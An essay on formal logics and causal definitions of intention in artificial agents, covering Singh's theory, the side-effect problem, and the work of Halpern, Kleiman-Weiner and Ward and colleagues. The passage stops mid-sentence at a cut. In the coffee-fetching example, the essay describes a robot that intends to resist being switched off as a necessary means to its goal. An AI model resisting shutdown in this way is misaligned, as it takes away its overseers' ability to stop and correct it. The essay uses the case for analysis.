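# Intention, know-how and reliable success in artificial agents

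## How can an agent's choices be described from the outside?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, such as a household robot or a cash machine. People commonly describe agents in mental terms, saying that the robot *intends* to warm the room or that the cash machine *knows how* to pay out money. Formal theories of agency give these words exact meanings, so that a designer can use them in a specification and then prove whether a system meets it. The classic theories date from the 1980s and 1990s and build on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Munindar Singh's *Multiagent Systems* (1994) is the fullest attempt to join intention and know-how. His *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification* (1995) revises and simplifies that theory.

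Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if its current course of action aims at that outcome. It knows how to achieve an outcome if it can bring the outcome about and can pick the right action at each step. The 1995 paper uses a cash machine to show that an agent can have the intention without the know-how. The machine finds a valid card and intends to pay, but it has run out of notes, or its rollers have jammed. A conventional specification would require only that the machine pays when the card is valid and there is enough money inside. This doesn't distinguish whether the machine is trying to pay from whether it can. A designer who makes that distinction can also specify more useful behaviour, such as offering a smaller sum when the machine cannot supply the amount the customer wants.

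Intention and know-how are both concepts from philosophy. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is the case; a person can know many facts about swimming and still be unable to swim. Logicians and computer scientists who formalized knowledge mostly dealt with facts and assumed that know-how would pose no special difficulty, and the opening chapter of *Multiagent Systems* names Ryle as the notable exception. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intention as a commitment to a plan. Someone with such a commitment normally stops reconsidering the plan and fits later decisions around it. Ryle and Bratman wrote about people, but Singh needed definitions that would also fit machines, including those whose workings the designer cannot inspect.

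### Why start from actions and outcomes?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for one way of predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system as rational, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on what the system was designed to do. The intentional stance is worth taking only where it helps, and crediting a thermostat with a wish for a steady temperature does not improve predictions of its behavior.

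Singh bases a working definition on this usefulness. In his opening chapter, a system counts as intelligent if people need concepts such as intention and belief to understand or predict its behaviour. He sets aside how, or whether, the system represents its beliefs internally. In the preface he goes further and says he would discard any formalization that forced the designer to go into the "innards" of the system.

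This rule is useful in practice because different people build and replace the parts of a large system at different times. In one of Singh's examples, a pilot asks an air-traffic controller for permission to land, and the controller asks a colleague which runway is free. Any of the three may be a person or a program. The designer wants to swap one controller for another without rewriting the specification, which is possible only if the specification describes what the controllers must intend, know and be able to do. A definition that referred to a stored list of goals would not apply to a controller without such a list.

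The same specification should also cover agents that plan ahead and agents that simply react. A robot walking down a hall cannot work out its exact path in advance, because people and objects in the hall will move. *Technical Framework*, the second chapter of Singh's book, therefore describes behaviour using *strategies*, which are abstract descriptions of what an agent is to bring about. A strategy is built from elements of the form "achieve q", where q is some condition. These elements can be placed in sequence, made to depend on a test, or repeated in a loop. Fetching the newspaper and checking the mail are separate strategies for a household robot, but they share steps such as reaching the front door and getting down the porch. Neither strategy specifies how the robot places its feet on a wet porch. A strategy adds nothing to what the agent can do, and the agent need not store it, since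 it may be only the designer's compact description of a program or a piece of hardware.

### Moments, scenarios and simultaneous actions

To describe what an agent could do, as well as what it does, a designer needs a model with more than one possible future. Singh's model begins with a set of *moments*. Each moment has a definite state of the world, made up of the basic facts (atomic propositions) that hold there, and the same state can recur at different moments. A transitive earlier-than relation orders the moments, and no moment precedes itself. Each moment has a single past, but time may branch after it.

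A *scenario* at a moment is one complete possible future, which follows a single branch from that moment for as long as the branch continues. An agent influences which scenario comes about by choosing among basic actions. Singh calls these "package deals", because an agent can choose the action but not which of its possible futures follows. The outcome also depends on events in the environment and on other agents, who act at the same time. Singh deliberately departed from earlier formal work, which tended to let only one agent act at a time and to give every action the same length. In the 1994 model, actions may overlap and vary in duration, and waiting counts as an action. The 1995 paper returns to actions of one unit each to keep the definitions short. In the book's version, an agent always succeeds in performing a basic action that it tries, but what the action leads to is uncertain.

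Singh illustrates the model with a robot and a second agent in a cold room. The robot turns on either high heat or medium heat. At the same time, the other agent either opens a window or turns on a light. Their choices combine into four cases, each of which is one scenario if we ignore later branching.

| Scenario | Robot | Other agent | Does the room warm quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High heat | Opens the window | Yes |
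| 2 | High heat | Turns on the light | Yes |
| 3 | Medium heat | Opens the window | No |
| 4 | Medium heat | Turns on the light | Yes |

The outcome of interest, written w, is that the room warms quickly. In Singh's version, the room eventually becomes warm in every scenario, even with medium heat and an open window, so warmth alone would not distinguish one choice from another.

By choosing high heat, the robot rules out both medium-heat scenarios. It can't control whether the window opens, but high heat *forces* the outcome w, meaning that w occurs whatever the other agent does. With medium heat, whether w occurs depends on the other agent.

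Only one of the possible futures at each moment happens, and Singh calls it the *real scenario*. If the robot chooses medium heat and the other agent turns on the light, the fourth scenario is the real one, and the room warms quickly although the robot did nothing to force it. Singh assigns a real scenario to every moment in the model, including moments that the world never reaches, so that a designer can also ask what would have happened from there. For consistency, he requires that the real scenario at any later moment on a real scenario be the rest of that same scenario.

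An agent's wants do not affect which scenarios are possible. Singh ensures this with a constraint he calls *weak determinism*, under which the physical facts at a moment fix the range of futures open from there. The agents' intentions and beliefs help determine which of those futures happens. A robot that intends to keep the room cool still has high heat available, and the first two rows of the table do not change. Singh considered the alternative, in which the physical state also fixes what the agents intend. An action the agent declines would then have the same status as a physically impossible one, and a designer could no longer describe the agent's choices.

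James Allen, who developed a rival theory of action in 1984, objected to the use of branching time in such a model. He argued that people need branching futures only because they do not know what will happen, and that they reason about an unknown past in much the same way. *Technical Framework* replies that this confuses a model with a representation of someone's knowledge. An observer who knew everything about the cold room would still need four scenarios to state what the robot and the other agent could each do. The reply seems right for describing an agent's choices, since a model with a single line of time cannot represent the action that the robot did not take.

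### What an agent cannot tell apart

Singh models ignorance separately, by specifying for each agent which moments it cannot distinguish from one another. The agent *knows* something if it is true at every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

Suppose a robot registers its own actions but has no thermometer and cannot see the window or the light. After turning on medium heat, it cannot tell whether it is at the end of the third scenario's first step or the fourth's. Even if the room has warmed quickly, the robot does not know this, because the room is still cold at one of the moments it cannot rule out. After turning on high heat, it again cannot tell what the other agent did, but the room has warmed quickly in both cases, so the robot knows that w holds without measuring anything.

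In the 1995 paper, indistinguishability is an equivalence relation: every moment is indistinguishable from itself, the relation holds in both directions, and two moments that are each indistinguishable from a third are indistinguishable from each other. It follows that whatever an agent knows is true, that the agent knows what it knows, and that it also knows what it does not know. Singh, Rao and Georgeff point out in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logics for distributed artificial intelligence, that the last of these is a strong assumption to make about a limited agent. Singh adopted it for simplicity and thought that a weaker relation would do for most purposes. The definition also implies that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealization that is harder to remove and that no real reasoner satisfies. Singh concedes that this is a weakness in a theory of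 human thought but considers it acceptable in a theory of computing systems.

Five symbols are enough to state the definitions and results built on this model.

| Symbol | Reading | When it is true | In the heating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | "eventually" | The condition holds now or later on a given scenario | F w is true on scenarios 1, 2 and 4 |
| A | "on all scenarios" | The statement holds on every scenario that starts at this moment | A F w is false at the start, because of scenario 3 |
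| E | "on some scenario" | The statement holds on at least one scenario that starts at this moment | E F w is true at the start |
| R | "on the real scenario" | The statement holds on the one scenario that in fact happens | R F w is true at the start if scenario 4 is real |
| K | "the agent knows that" | The statement holds at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from this one | For the robot without a thermometer, K w is true after high heat and false after medium heat |

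F makes sense only relative to a particular scenario, so A, E or R usually precedes it. E and A can each be defined using the other and "not", since a condition holds on some scenario exactly when it does not fail on all of them. The order of the symbols also matters. K A F w means that the agent knows the outcome is bound to occur, while A F K w means that, however things turn out, the agent will at some point know that the outcome has occurred.

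### What "objective" does and does not mean here

Singh wanted to ground terms such as intention objectively, in agents' actions and architectures. He succeeded in one respect, because a statement about what the robot can force or what it knows is true or false given a model and a moment, regardless of what the robot or an onlooker believes about it. For example, anyone who accepts the table above has to accept that high heat forces w.

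Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses of logic in this field. An agent may use a logic internally to do its own reasoning, in which case the logic must require little computation, or a designer may use one from the outside to prove things about the agent. Singh's theory is of the external kind, which makes it simpler. An agent that reasons for itself must be ready to withdraw conclusions when it learns something new, whereas a designer can treat conclusions as final if, according to the opening chapter, the model the designer builds already includes every relevant condition.

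That condition is hard to meet even for one cold room. The table has no row in which the boiler fails or a third person props open the front door. If either can happen, high heat no longer forces the room to warm quickly, and the proof that it does holds only for the model. The choice of vocabulary also matters, as the difference between "warm" and "warm quickly" showed. Singh acknowledges that choosing the right facts and basic actions is an important part of building a model, but he leaves that task, and the automatic generation of good models, to others.

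Singh also thinks that no formalization captures every informal aspect of a mental concept, and that these aspects may contradict one another anyway. He compares mental concepts to the sixteenth-century notion of impetus, from which physicists developed both momentum and kinetic energy. Both are correct, and each suits a different calculation. A rival definition of intention could also be sound but serve some purpose other than specifying machines.

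The designer must also specify, for every agent at every moment, the strategy the agent is following (in the 1994 version of the model) or the set of scenarios it prefers (in the 1995 version). The logic does not generate either, so the designer has to take this information from the agent's program, where that is available, or infer it from what the agent does.

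## When does an agent intend an outcome, judged by what it does?

Singh's 1994 definition of intention is based on the strategy an agent is following. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome occurs in every scenario where the agent successfully carries out its strategy. *Intentions*, the third chapter of Singh's book, develops this definition and tests it against what philosophers had written about human intention.

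The definition covers only future conditions in the world, such as there being paper in a tray. Philosophers also ask whether a movement is intentional at the time it happens. In a popular example, a man intends to move his arm, but the arm moves because a neurosurgeon sends a pulse through an electrode. Singh thought such puzzles had limited value in computer science.

### Strategies and the 1994 definition

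*Technical Framework* allows five forms of strategy. To apply the definition, a designer also needs to know when an agent has successfully carried out each of them.

| Strategy | Reading | When the agent has carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| skip | Do nothing | Immediately |
| do(q) | Achieve q | At the first moment at which q holds, which may be the present one |
| Y1; Y2 | Y1, then Y2 | When it has carried out Y1 and then, starting from there, Y2 |
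| if q then Y1 else Y2 | Choose by a test | When it has carried out Y1, if q holds at the start, or Y2, if q does not |
| while q do Y1 | Repeat Y1 as long as q holds | When q no longer holds, after a finite number of rounds (possibly none) |

Singh took these forms from a standard notation for computer programs and replaced its basic actions with conditions to achieve. Every branch in a strategy depends on a test, so the strategy always determines which condition the agent should achieve next. A step do(q) ends when q first holds, no matter who or what brought it about, so an agent can benefit from luck without changing its strategy.

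In the notation of the model, where A means "on all scenarios" and F means "eventually", an agent that is following strategy Y intends p if this formula is true:

A(⟨Y⟩true → F p)

Here ⟨Y⟩true means the agent successfully carries out Y in the given scenario. Scenarios where the strategy fails do not affect what the agent intends.

Singh's example is an agent that loads paper into a photocopier. Suppose its strategy is "if the tray is empty, then do(the agent holds a ream); do(there is paper in the tray), else skip". The tray is empty, and the cupboard contains two reams, A and B. In one scenario the agent loads ream A, in another it loads ream B, and in a third the tray sticks and no paper goes in. We can ignore the third scenario because the strategy fails there. In both of the others, the agent holds a ream and paper ends up in the tray, so it intends both outcomes. It doesn't intend to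 hold ream A, because it could have picked ream B and still carried out its strategy.

This matches Bratman's distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally. The agent picks up ream A intentionally, because it does so deliberately and knowingly, but it had no prior intention to pick that ream. Singh holds that only what an agent intends can explain its actions, although what it does intentionally along the way may help an observer estimate its priorities.

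The result depends on the cupboard containing a second ream. If it contains only ream A, the agent holds ream A in every successful scenario and so intends to hold it, even though the agent itself is the same.

*Intentions* gives six axioms for working out where a strategy leads, so a designer does not have to list scenarios by hand. It proves that the axioms are sound and complete relative to the underlying logic of time and action. The axioms break a strategy into steps. For example, carrying out "Y1; Y2" and arriving at p is equivalent to carrying out Y1 and reaching a moment from which Y2 leads to p. For do(q) to lead to p, either q and p must both hold already, or some basic action must take the agent to a moment from which do(q) still leads to p.

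### The 1995 definition

Singh's 1995 paper defines intention using the scenarios that an agent has selected, or prefers, rather than strategies. The model directly assigns each agent a set of these scenarios at each moment. The agent intends p if p eventually occurs on every scenario in the set.

The robot in the earlier example can turn on high or medium heat while another agent opens a window or turns on a light. If the robot selects all three scenarios in which the room warms quickly, it intends that the room warm quickly. It does not intend a breeze, because a breeze occurs only if the window opens, and the window opens in just one of the three. In Singh's version of the example, too, the robot intends to warm the room but not to create a breeze.

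Now suppose the robot selects only the two scenarios in which the other agent turns on the light. It still intends that the room warm quickly, but it now also intends that the light go on, which it cannot influence. If the other agent opens the window instead, neither selected scenario occurs, whichever heat the robot chooses. Singh uses a similar selection to show that agents can fail to realize their intentions no matter what they do.

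The 1995 definition is shorter and requires fewer basic concepts. It is also more general. Any strategy yields a selection of scenarios, those in which the agent successfully carries it out, and the two definitions agree about what the agent intends given that selection. But a designer can also select scenarios that do not correspond to any strategy.

Singh acknowledges that the newer version "ignores certain abstraction issues", but I think this understates the loss. In 1994 he criticized theories that merely postulate a set of preferred futures, because they do not explain how an agent's design could produce that preference. His 1994 definition ties each claim about intention to a strategy, which an engineer can build. It also applies to agents with no evident preferences, as long as they follow some strategy.

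Both versions cover only intentions to achieve an outcome. The 1995 paper mentions intentions to maintain a condition, which would help a designer prove that a system stays safe, but does not cover them for lack of space.

### What follows from having an intention

An agent that intends p and intends q also intends that both occur, in some order or at the same time. This is because the agent follows only one strategy at a moment, and both outcomes occur in every scenario where that strategy succeeds. A robot can therefore intend that a room become warm and that it become cool, as long as one happens after the other. Different agents' intentions may still conflict, as when two players in a zero-sum game each intend to win.

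Without further constraints, a model could assign an agent a strategy that can never succeed, such as do(false), which calls for achieving a contradiction. Since there are no successful scenarios, every outcome trivially occurs on all of them, so the agent intends everything. Singh rules this out by requiring that any strategy the model assigns to an agent succeed on at least one scenario. The corresponding requirement in 1995 is that the set of selected scenarios not be empty. With this requirement, an agent's intentions can all be satisfied together on at least one scenario.

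Intending an outcome does not ensure that it occurs, even if the agent never gives up. Singh's model allows a scenario in which an agent intends an outcome at every moment but the outcome never occurs, because the agent lacks the know-how or does not act on its intention.

The definition also leaves out persistence, whereas Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intentions as a special kind of persistent goal. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), Singh had derived intention from a degree of commitment, which measures how much effort an agent is willing to spend on an outcome. By 1994 he treated how long to persist as a separate question that depends on the costs and benefits of the agent's options.

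An agent can also intend an outcome without believing that it will occur. Bratman argued that a rational agent may do this but does not intend an outcome that it believes won't occur, a view he called the *asymmetry thesis*. Singh can express both parts of the thesis because his model identifies a real scenario at each moment. He requires the agent to consider possible at least one moment whose real scenario includes the outcome (the "hopeful" alternative), so the agent cannot believe that the outcome won't occur. If the agent also considers possible a moment whose real scenario does not include the outcome (the "cautious" alternative), it does not believe that the outcome will occur. A robot can thus turn on medium heat, intending to warm the room quickly, without believing that the window will stay shut. Singh also suggests that the agent must at least believe that success is possible.

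Some rival theories connect intention and belief more closely. James Allen treated an intention to act as the agent's belief that it will carry out a plan that includes the action. Singh objects that an agent can have this belief without being committed to trying again if the action fails, and that agents intend to prevent some of the things they expect. Werner's 1991 theory requires agents to believe they can achieve whatever they intend. Singh considers this too strong because agents often intend outcomes they cannot guarantee.

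### Are side effects intended?

Bratman described a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes the explosion will also destroy the school next door. According to Bratman, the bomber does not thereby intend to destroy the school. Rao and Georgeff called the task of accounting for such cases the *side-effect problem*.

Singh claims that his theory avoids the problem because beliefs don't affect what an agent intends. An agent can intend p, believe that p always brings q with it, and yet not intend q, but only if the belief is false. If the bomber is right, the school is destroyed in every scenario where the attack succeeds, so the bomber intends its destruction by Singh's definition. The 1995 paper claims the same advantage, but its model contains only knowledge, which is always true, so an agent that intends p and knows that p always brings q with it must also intend q.

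Singh gives the example of a patient who intends to have an operation, which he stipulates entails a day in hospital. He accepts that a person may intend the operation without intending the stay, but by his definition the patient intends both. Suppose the patient must also sign a consent form before the operation. Signing the form is a means and the stay is a side effect, but the definition doesn't distinguish them because both occur on every successful scenario. Bratman thought that a rational agent intends the necessary means to its ends, so the definition is right to count signing the form as intended but wrong to count the stay.

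By this definition, an agent also intends everything that is already true, because "eventually" includes the present moment. It also intends whatever is bound to happen, such as tomorrow's sunrise. In Singh's cold room, the room eventually becomes warm on all four scenarios, so every agent intends that it become warm, whatever the agent's strategy. A designer could exclude these cases by requiring that an intended outcome fail to occur on at least one scenario. This requirement would not exclude the hospital stay, because the patient can avoid it by declining the operation.

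Singh accepts that his definition is wrong about people but thinks it is tolerable for specifying machines. His main argument is that if q is a logical consequence of p, no possible action achieves p without q, so nothing an agent does could show an observer that it was aiming at p alone. He also argues that a designer may reasonably require an artificial agent to have worked out its priorities, and may then hold it responsible for everything its chosen course entails. Finally, theories that avoid closure under logical consequence easily become technically intractable.

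The argument about what an observer could detect works for strict logical consequences. It applies to the hospital stay only because of Singh's stipulation, and it does not apply to the school. In practice, such side effects follow from the agent's circumstances, and an observer can ask what the agent would do if those were different. A patient who could have the same operation as day surgery would probably go home that evening, which suggests that the stay was never the aim. Causal definitions of intention use such comparisons. The patient's strategy in the 1994 model also reflects the difference between the aim and the side effect, since it may be just do(the operation has taken place), with no mention of a hospital. But the designer loses this information when replacing the strategy with the set of scenarios on which it succeeds.

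Singh concedes that closure remains a shortcoming for clarifying what intention is. He cites the computer scientist Allen Newell, who called descriptions at this level "radically incomplete" because they can miss whole ranges of behaviour. He also cites Robert Boyer's view that the only safe way to use such a theory is to check each conclusion for improper reliance on closure. This is a serious restriction, since people can normally use a theorem without re-examining its proof. The book's last chapter, *Conclusions and Future Work*, describes the failure to model the limits of real reasoners as perhaps the approach's key limitation. Singh and Nicholas Asher had also developed a logic that avoids closure by describing the agent's internal representations, but a designer may not know these early in a project or when analysing a system that someone else built.

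### Can a theory separate outcomes that always occur together?

Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, reject closure even as an idealization. Even a perfect reasoner, which might know every consequence of what it knows, would not intend every consequence of what it intends. They propose a *hyperintensional* logic, which can treat two statements differently even when they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances.

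An agent may intend something without intending what follows from it. One proposed reason is ignorance. Someone can intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because they don't know that it comes from animal products. Another is lack of control. A citizen of a monarchy intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. The statements "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are then true in the same circumstances, but she doesn't intend the spending, because it isn't up to her. Theories that explain why agents don't intend everything that follows from their intentions by limiting what they are aware of don't help with this case, because the citizen knows how the monarch spends the money.

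The closest earlier theory is Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein's, from 2023. It relates intentions to the agent's *decision problem*, the question of what to do. They represent this question by dividing all possible worlds into non-overlapping groups, one for each complete answer. In the more refined version of their theory, an agent can intend a statement only if the statement's subject matter is part of the decision problem, so many side effects don't count as intended. But two basic statements that are true in the same worlds have the same subject matter, so an agent that intends one also intends the other.

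Khaitovich and Özgün use the example of a ticket clerk to illustrate a related difficulty. The clerk works at a station with two platforms, and a train leaves each platform every hour. A customer asks for a ticket to train (2;13), and the clerk looks for it in a pile of 48. The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00 but is attending only to the train's number. Under Beddor and Goldstein's theory, if the clerk intends to give the customer a ticket for that train, the clerk must also intend that the ticket be for a train from platform 2 and that it be for a train at 13:00.

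The 2025 theory treats decision problems as basic objects, some of which are parts of others, and specifies which problems each statement would at least partly solve. An agent intends p if two conditions are met:

- p is true in every world that satisfies the agent's intentions;
- p at least partly solves the problem that the agent is working on.

The first condition is close to Singh's 1995 definition without time, and the second is new. One possible world, in which p and q are both true, is enough to prove that closure fails. The agent is working on problem a, which p partly solves. Since q partly solves only a different problem, b, and the combination of a and b, the agent intends p but not q.

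The theory keeps a restricted form of closure. If q follows from something the agent intends, and q also partly solves the agent's problem, then the agent intends q. This lets a designer separate the patient's consent form, which helps solve the problem of how to get the operation, from the hospital stay, which need not. The theory also holds that an agent that intends p and intends q intends both together. Some philosophers dispute this because it pushes agents towards one large compound intention. Singh's agents already have something like that, since each follows a single strategy at a time.

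The drawback is that someone has to specify which problem the agent is working on and which statements would solve it. A clerk thinking about the train number and a clerk thinking about the platform and time hand over the same ticket. They would act differently only in other circumstances, for example if the station changed its numbering. A designer who sets the agent's task can specify the problem and its solutions, but an observer who has only seen a clerk hand over a few tickets cannot. That observer's evidence may support only Singh's coarser definition.

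### Does a thermostat have intentions?

A thermostat seems to follow the strategy "if the room is below 20 degrees, then do(the room is at 20 degrees), else skip". By the 1994 definition, it therefore intends that a cold room reach 20 degrees. Singh welcomes this sort of result. He argues in *Technical Framework* that strategies can describe almost any terminating behaviour that a programmer could write in a language such as Pascal. A designer can then attribute intentions even to systems that nobody had presented as pursuing goals.

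The restriction to terminating behaviour matters because a real thermostat repeats its cycle indefinitely. An agent completes a "while" strategy only when the loop ends, and "while true do Y" never ends. A thermostat with that strategy would have no successful scenarios, so it would intend everything, including a freezing room. Singh requires that a strategy be able to succeed, so the designer cannot assign this one. The designer must instead describe the thermostat one cycle at a time, or add the maintenance intentions that the 1995 paper omits.

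Satisfying the formula also doesn't make a thermostat an agent in Singh's sense, because a thermostat fails the test of usefulness in *Multiagent Systems*. The formal definition doesn't include that test, so the observer has to apply it separately. Under the definition, even a system that passes the test can intend an outcome without being aware of it or committed to it. It also doesn't need any beliefs about the outcome unless the designer adds constraints.

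A sceptic might say that machines have no intentions of their own and merely reflect their designers' intentions. Singh gives three replies:

- Some systems that people describe in terms of intentions, such as markets, have no unique designer.
- A designer's intentions are general, for example that an overloaded agent should seek help, whereas the agent's concern a particular case, such as asking its nearest neighbour for help now.
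- The designer is usually absent while the system runs and will not have anticipated every situation. If the designer's intentions settled the matter, no system would ever perform incorrectly.

I find the last reply most convincing. If an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, it heats a room that is already warm, and knowing that the designer wanted a steady temperature does not help predict what it will do.

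It can still be unclear which strategy a system is following. When the room is cold, the thermostat's strategy might be do(the heater is on) instead of do(the room is at 20 degrees). If the heater always warms the room and nothing else can, the thermostat intends both outcomes under either description. The descriptions imply different intentions if the model includes a scenario in which the heater runs but an open window keeps the room cold, or one in which sunshine warms the room while the heater stays off. An observer could test which description fits by unplugging the heater. A thermostat does nothing further to warm the room, which supports the narrower description. If a household robot responded by closing the window and lighting a fire, the observer would have reason to conclude that it intends the room to be warm.

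## Can cause and effect tell intended outcomes from side effects?

An observer can unplug a thermostat's heater and watch whether the thermostat behaves differently. Causal definitions of intention turn this kind of test into a formula. They require a causal model, which states how some facts depend on others, and a *utility function*, which represents the agent's preferences by giving each complete outcome a number. An analyst can then ask whether the agent would have acted as it did if its action had not affected a particular outcome.

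A causal model consists of variables and equations. In the heating example, one equation could make the speed of warming depend on the heat setting and the window. The analyst can *intervene* by fixing a variable at a chosen value, ignoring its usual equation, and working out the consequences. Interventions can separate events that always occur together. For example, the analyst can suppose that the school next to the munitions plant collapses even though no bomb falls. Singh's scenarios contain only futures that are really possible, so they don't allow this comparison.

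### Would the agent still have acted?

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that it maximizes *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

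Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a. Let EU(a′, Y as under a) be the expected utility of an alternative, a′, if the variables in a set Y still took the values that a would have given them. An agent that performs a intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set Y that meets two conditions:

- for some alternative a′, EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, Y as under a);
- no smaller set contained in Y meets the first condition.

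The first condition means that the agent has no reason left to prefer *a* once the outcomes in *Y* are guaranteed. The second excludes any outcome that was not part of the agent's reason for preferring *a*.

In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. For Louis, Rufus's death has a utility of 100, Sibella's death has a utility of 0, and going to jail has a utility of −200. If we assume that the bomb is certain to kill both and that Louis puts his chance of jail at 10%, planting it has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80. In a second version, each death has a utility of 50, so the total is again 80. The table shows the utility of not planting the bomb, depending on which deaths would occur anyway.

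| Deaths that would occur anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, if Rufus would die anyway, not planting the bomb would be at least as good for Louis as planting it, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies but not whether Sibella does. In the second, this is true only if both Rufus and Sibella would die anyway, so he intends to affect both deaths. The simple idea would wrongly suggest that he intends neither death here, because he would still plant the bomb to kill one of them if it could not affect the other.

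An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. The agent intends the value with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible after its action. In this case, that value is the patient's survival.

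By this rule, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5 million intends to win $5 million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this odd and would rather say that the buyer "hopes" to win. Likewise, they would say that a doctor who operates with a 30% chance of complete remission hopes for that result. In their view, the rule fits ordinary use of "intends" when an action's result is certain or nearly certain. It may also make sense to say that people hope for every reasonably good outcome, such as any prize over $10,000 or a remission of ten years.

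Whether the chance of success matters depends on the purpose of the description. The doctor operates to cure the patient whether the chance is 30% or 95%, so "intends" explains the operation equally well in both cases, but it is much less useful for predicting how the patient will do. Criminal law is concerned with the reason for the act. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites the case of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he happens to hit, he still intended the killing, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

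### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account. In their version, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that some other action would cause the same outcome would have made that action just as good for the agent.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He therefore intended the payment but not the loss of the car. The test also gives Bratman's answer about the bomber, who would still attack the munitions plant if the school were already in ruins.

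Necessary means count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any that were guaranteed to happen anyway. The same test classes the hospital patient's signing of the consent form as intended and the stay in hospital as a side effect. The patient could skip signing if the form were already signed, but would still need the operation even if the stay were guaranteed.

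The full definition also accounts for chance. A spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive, and a submarine enters the minefield by accident. The spy intentionally causes the loss of submarines that follow the signals, but not the accidental losses, which would have happened whatever the spy did. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee an outcome only in particular *settings*, each of which fixes every chance factor in the model.

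Their robo-surgeon example illustrates the simpler test, without settings, but the refined test gives the same verdicts. A patient with a brain tumour has a small chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. Suppose that the chance of survival with surgery was 10% and that the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0. The refined test then runs as follows:

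1. Operating has an expected utility of 0.1, and withholding surgery has an expected utility of 0.
2. To test death, the analyst guarantees that withholding surgery would also lead to death. It would have done so anyway, so its value stays at 0, which is less than 0.1. The robot did not intend the death.
3. To test survival, the analyst supposes that withholding surgery would save the patient in exactly those settings where surgery would. Withholding is then also worth 0.1, which is just as good as operating. Survival was therefore the robot's reason for operating, and the robot would have caused it intentionally if the patient had lived.

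Ward and colleagues argue that the second step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 rule can class an outcome as intended even when the agent can't influence it. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos to maximize viewing time. Usually the user watches because of the recommendations, but sometimes the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which counts as even more viewing. Under the 2018 rule, the algorithm intends only the viewing logged while the user sleeps, because that is the best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition, it intends the ordinary viewing and not the sleep. They prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

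Both papers discuss a case of mistaken identity from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which whether the outcome was intended depends on the agent's own model. Another man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, and hitting one has no effect on the other. He wanted his uncle to die but did not believe the crash would cause this, so it can't have been his reason for crashing. He had no reason to want the pedestrian dead either. Staying on the road was better for him than crashing, even with no outcome guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to crash is therefore the empty set, so he intended nothing by crashing. An analyst who used the true model, in which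 the crash kills the uncle, could wrongly conclude that Louis intended the death.

### Can an agent intend what it cannot achieve?

Because these definitions use the agent's beliefs, an agent can intend an impossible outcome. English criminal law treats attempts the same way. Ashton describes a would-be bomber who unknowingly buys fake explosives from undercover police. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the bomber can still be guilty of an attempt, because a court judges intention on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. This rule can also help a defendant. A man who smuggled cannabis, believing that it was currency and that importing currency was illegal, had not intended to import a prohibited substance.

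Singh's definition gives a different result for the bomber because it applies only to strategies that can succeed in at least one scenario, and no scenario contains an explosion if the explosives are fake. A designer would have to describe the bomber's strategy differently, for example as pressing a button. This is acceptable for proving what a machine will bring about. But an investigator who wants to know whether an agent is dangerous would miss that the bomber was trying to cause an explosion and may buy real explosives next time.

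Ward and colleagues' definition requires the agent to believe that its decision can affect the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule doesn't always require this, as the sleeping viewer example shows. Under both accounts, the agent's beliefs can be false.

### Known side effects in criminal law

Bob may not have intended to destroy Alice's car, but few people would excuse him. Lawyers distinguish *direct intent*, which covers an agent's aims and the means to them, from *oblique intent*, which covers side effects the agent knows are practically certain. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. In England, this knowledge can be enough for a murder conviction.

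Ashton looked for definitions of intent that a court could apply to an algorithm, and drew twelve criteria mainly from British and American law. They can be grouped as follows:

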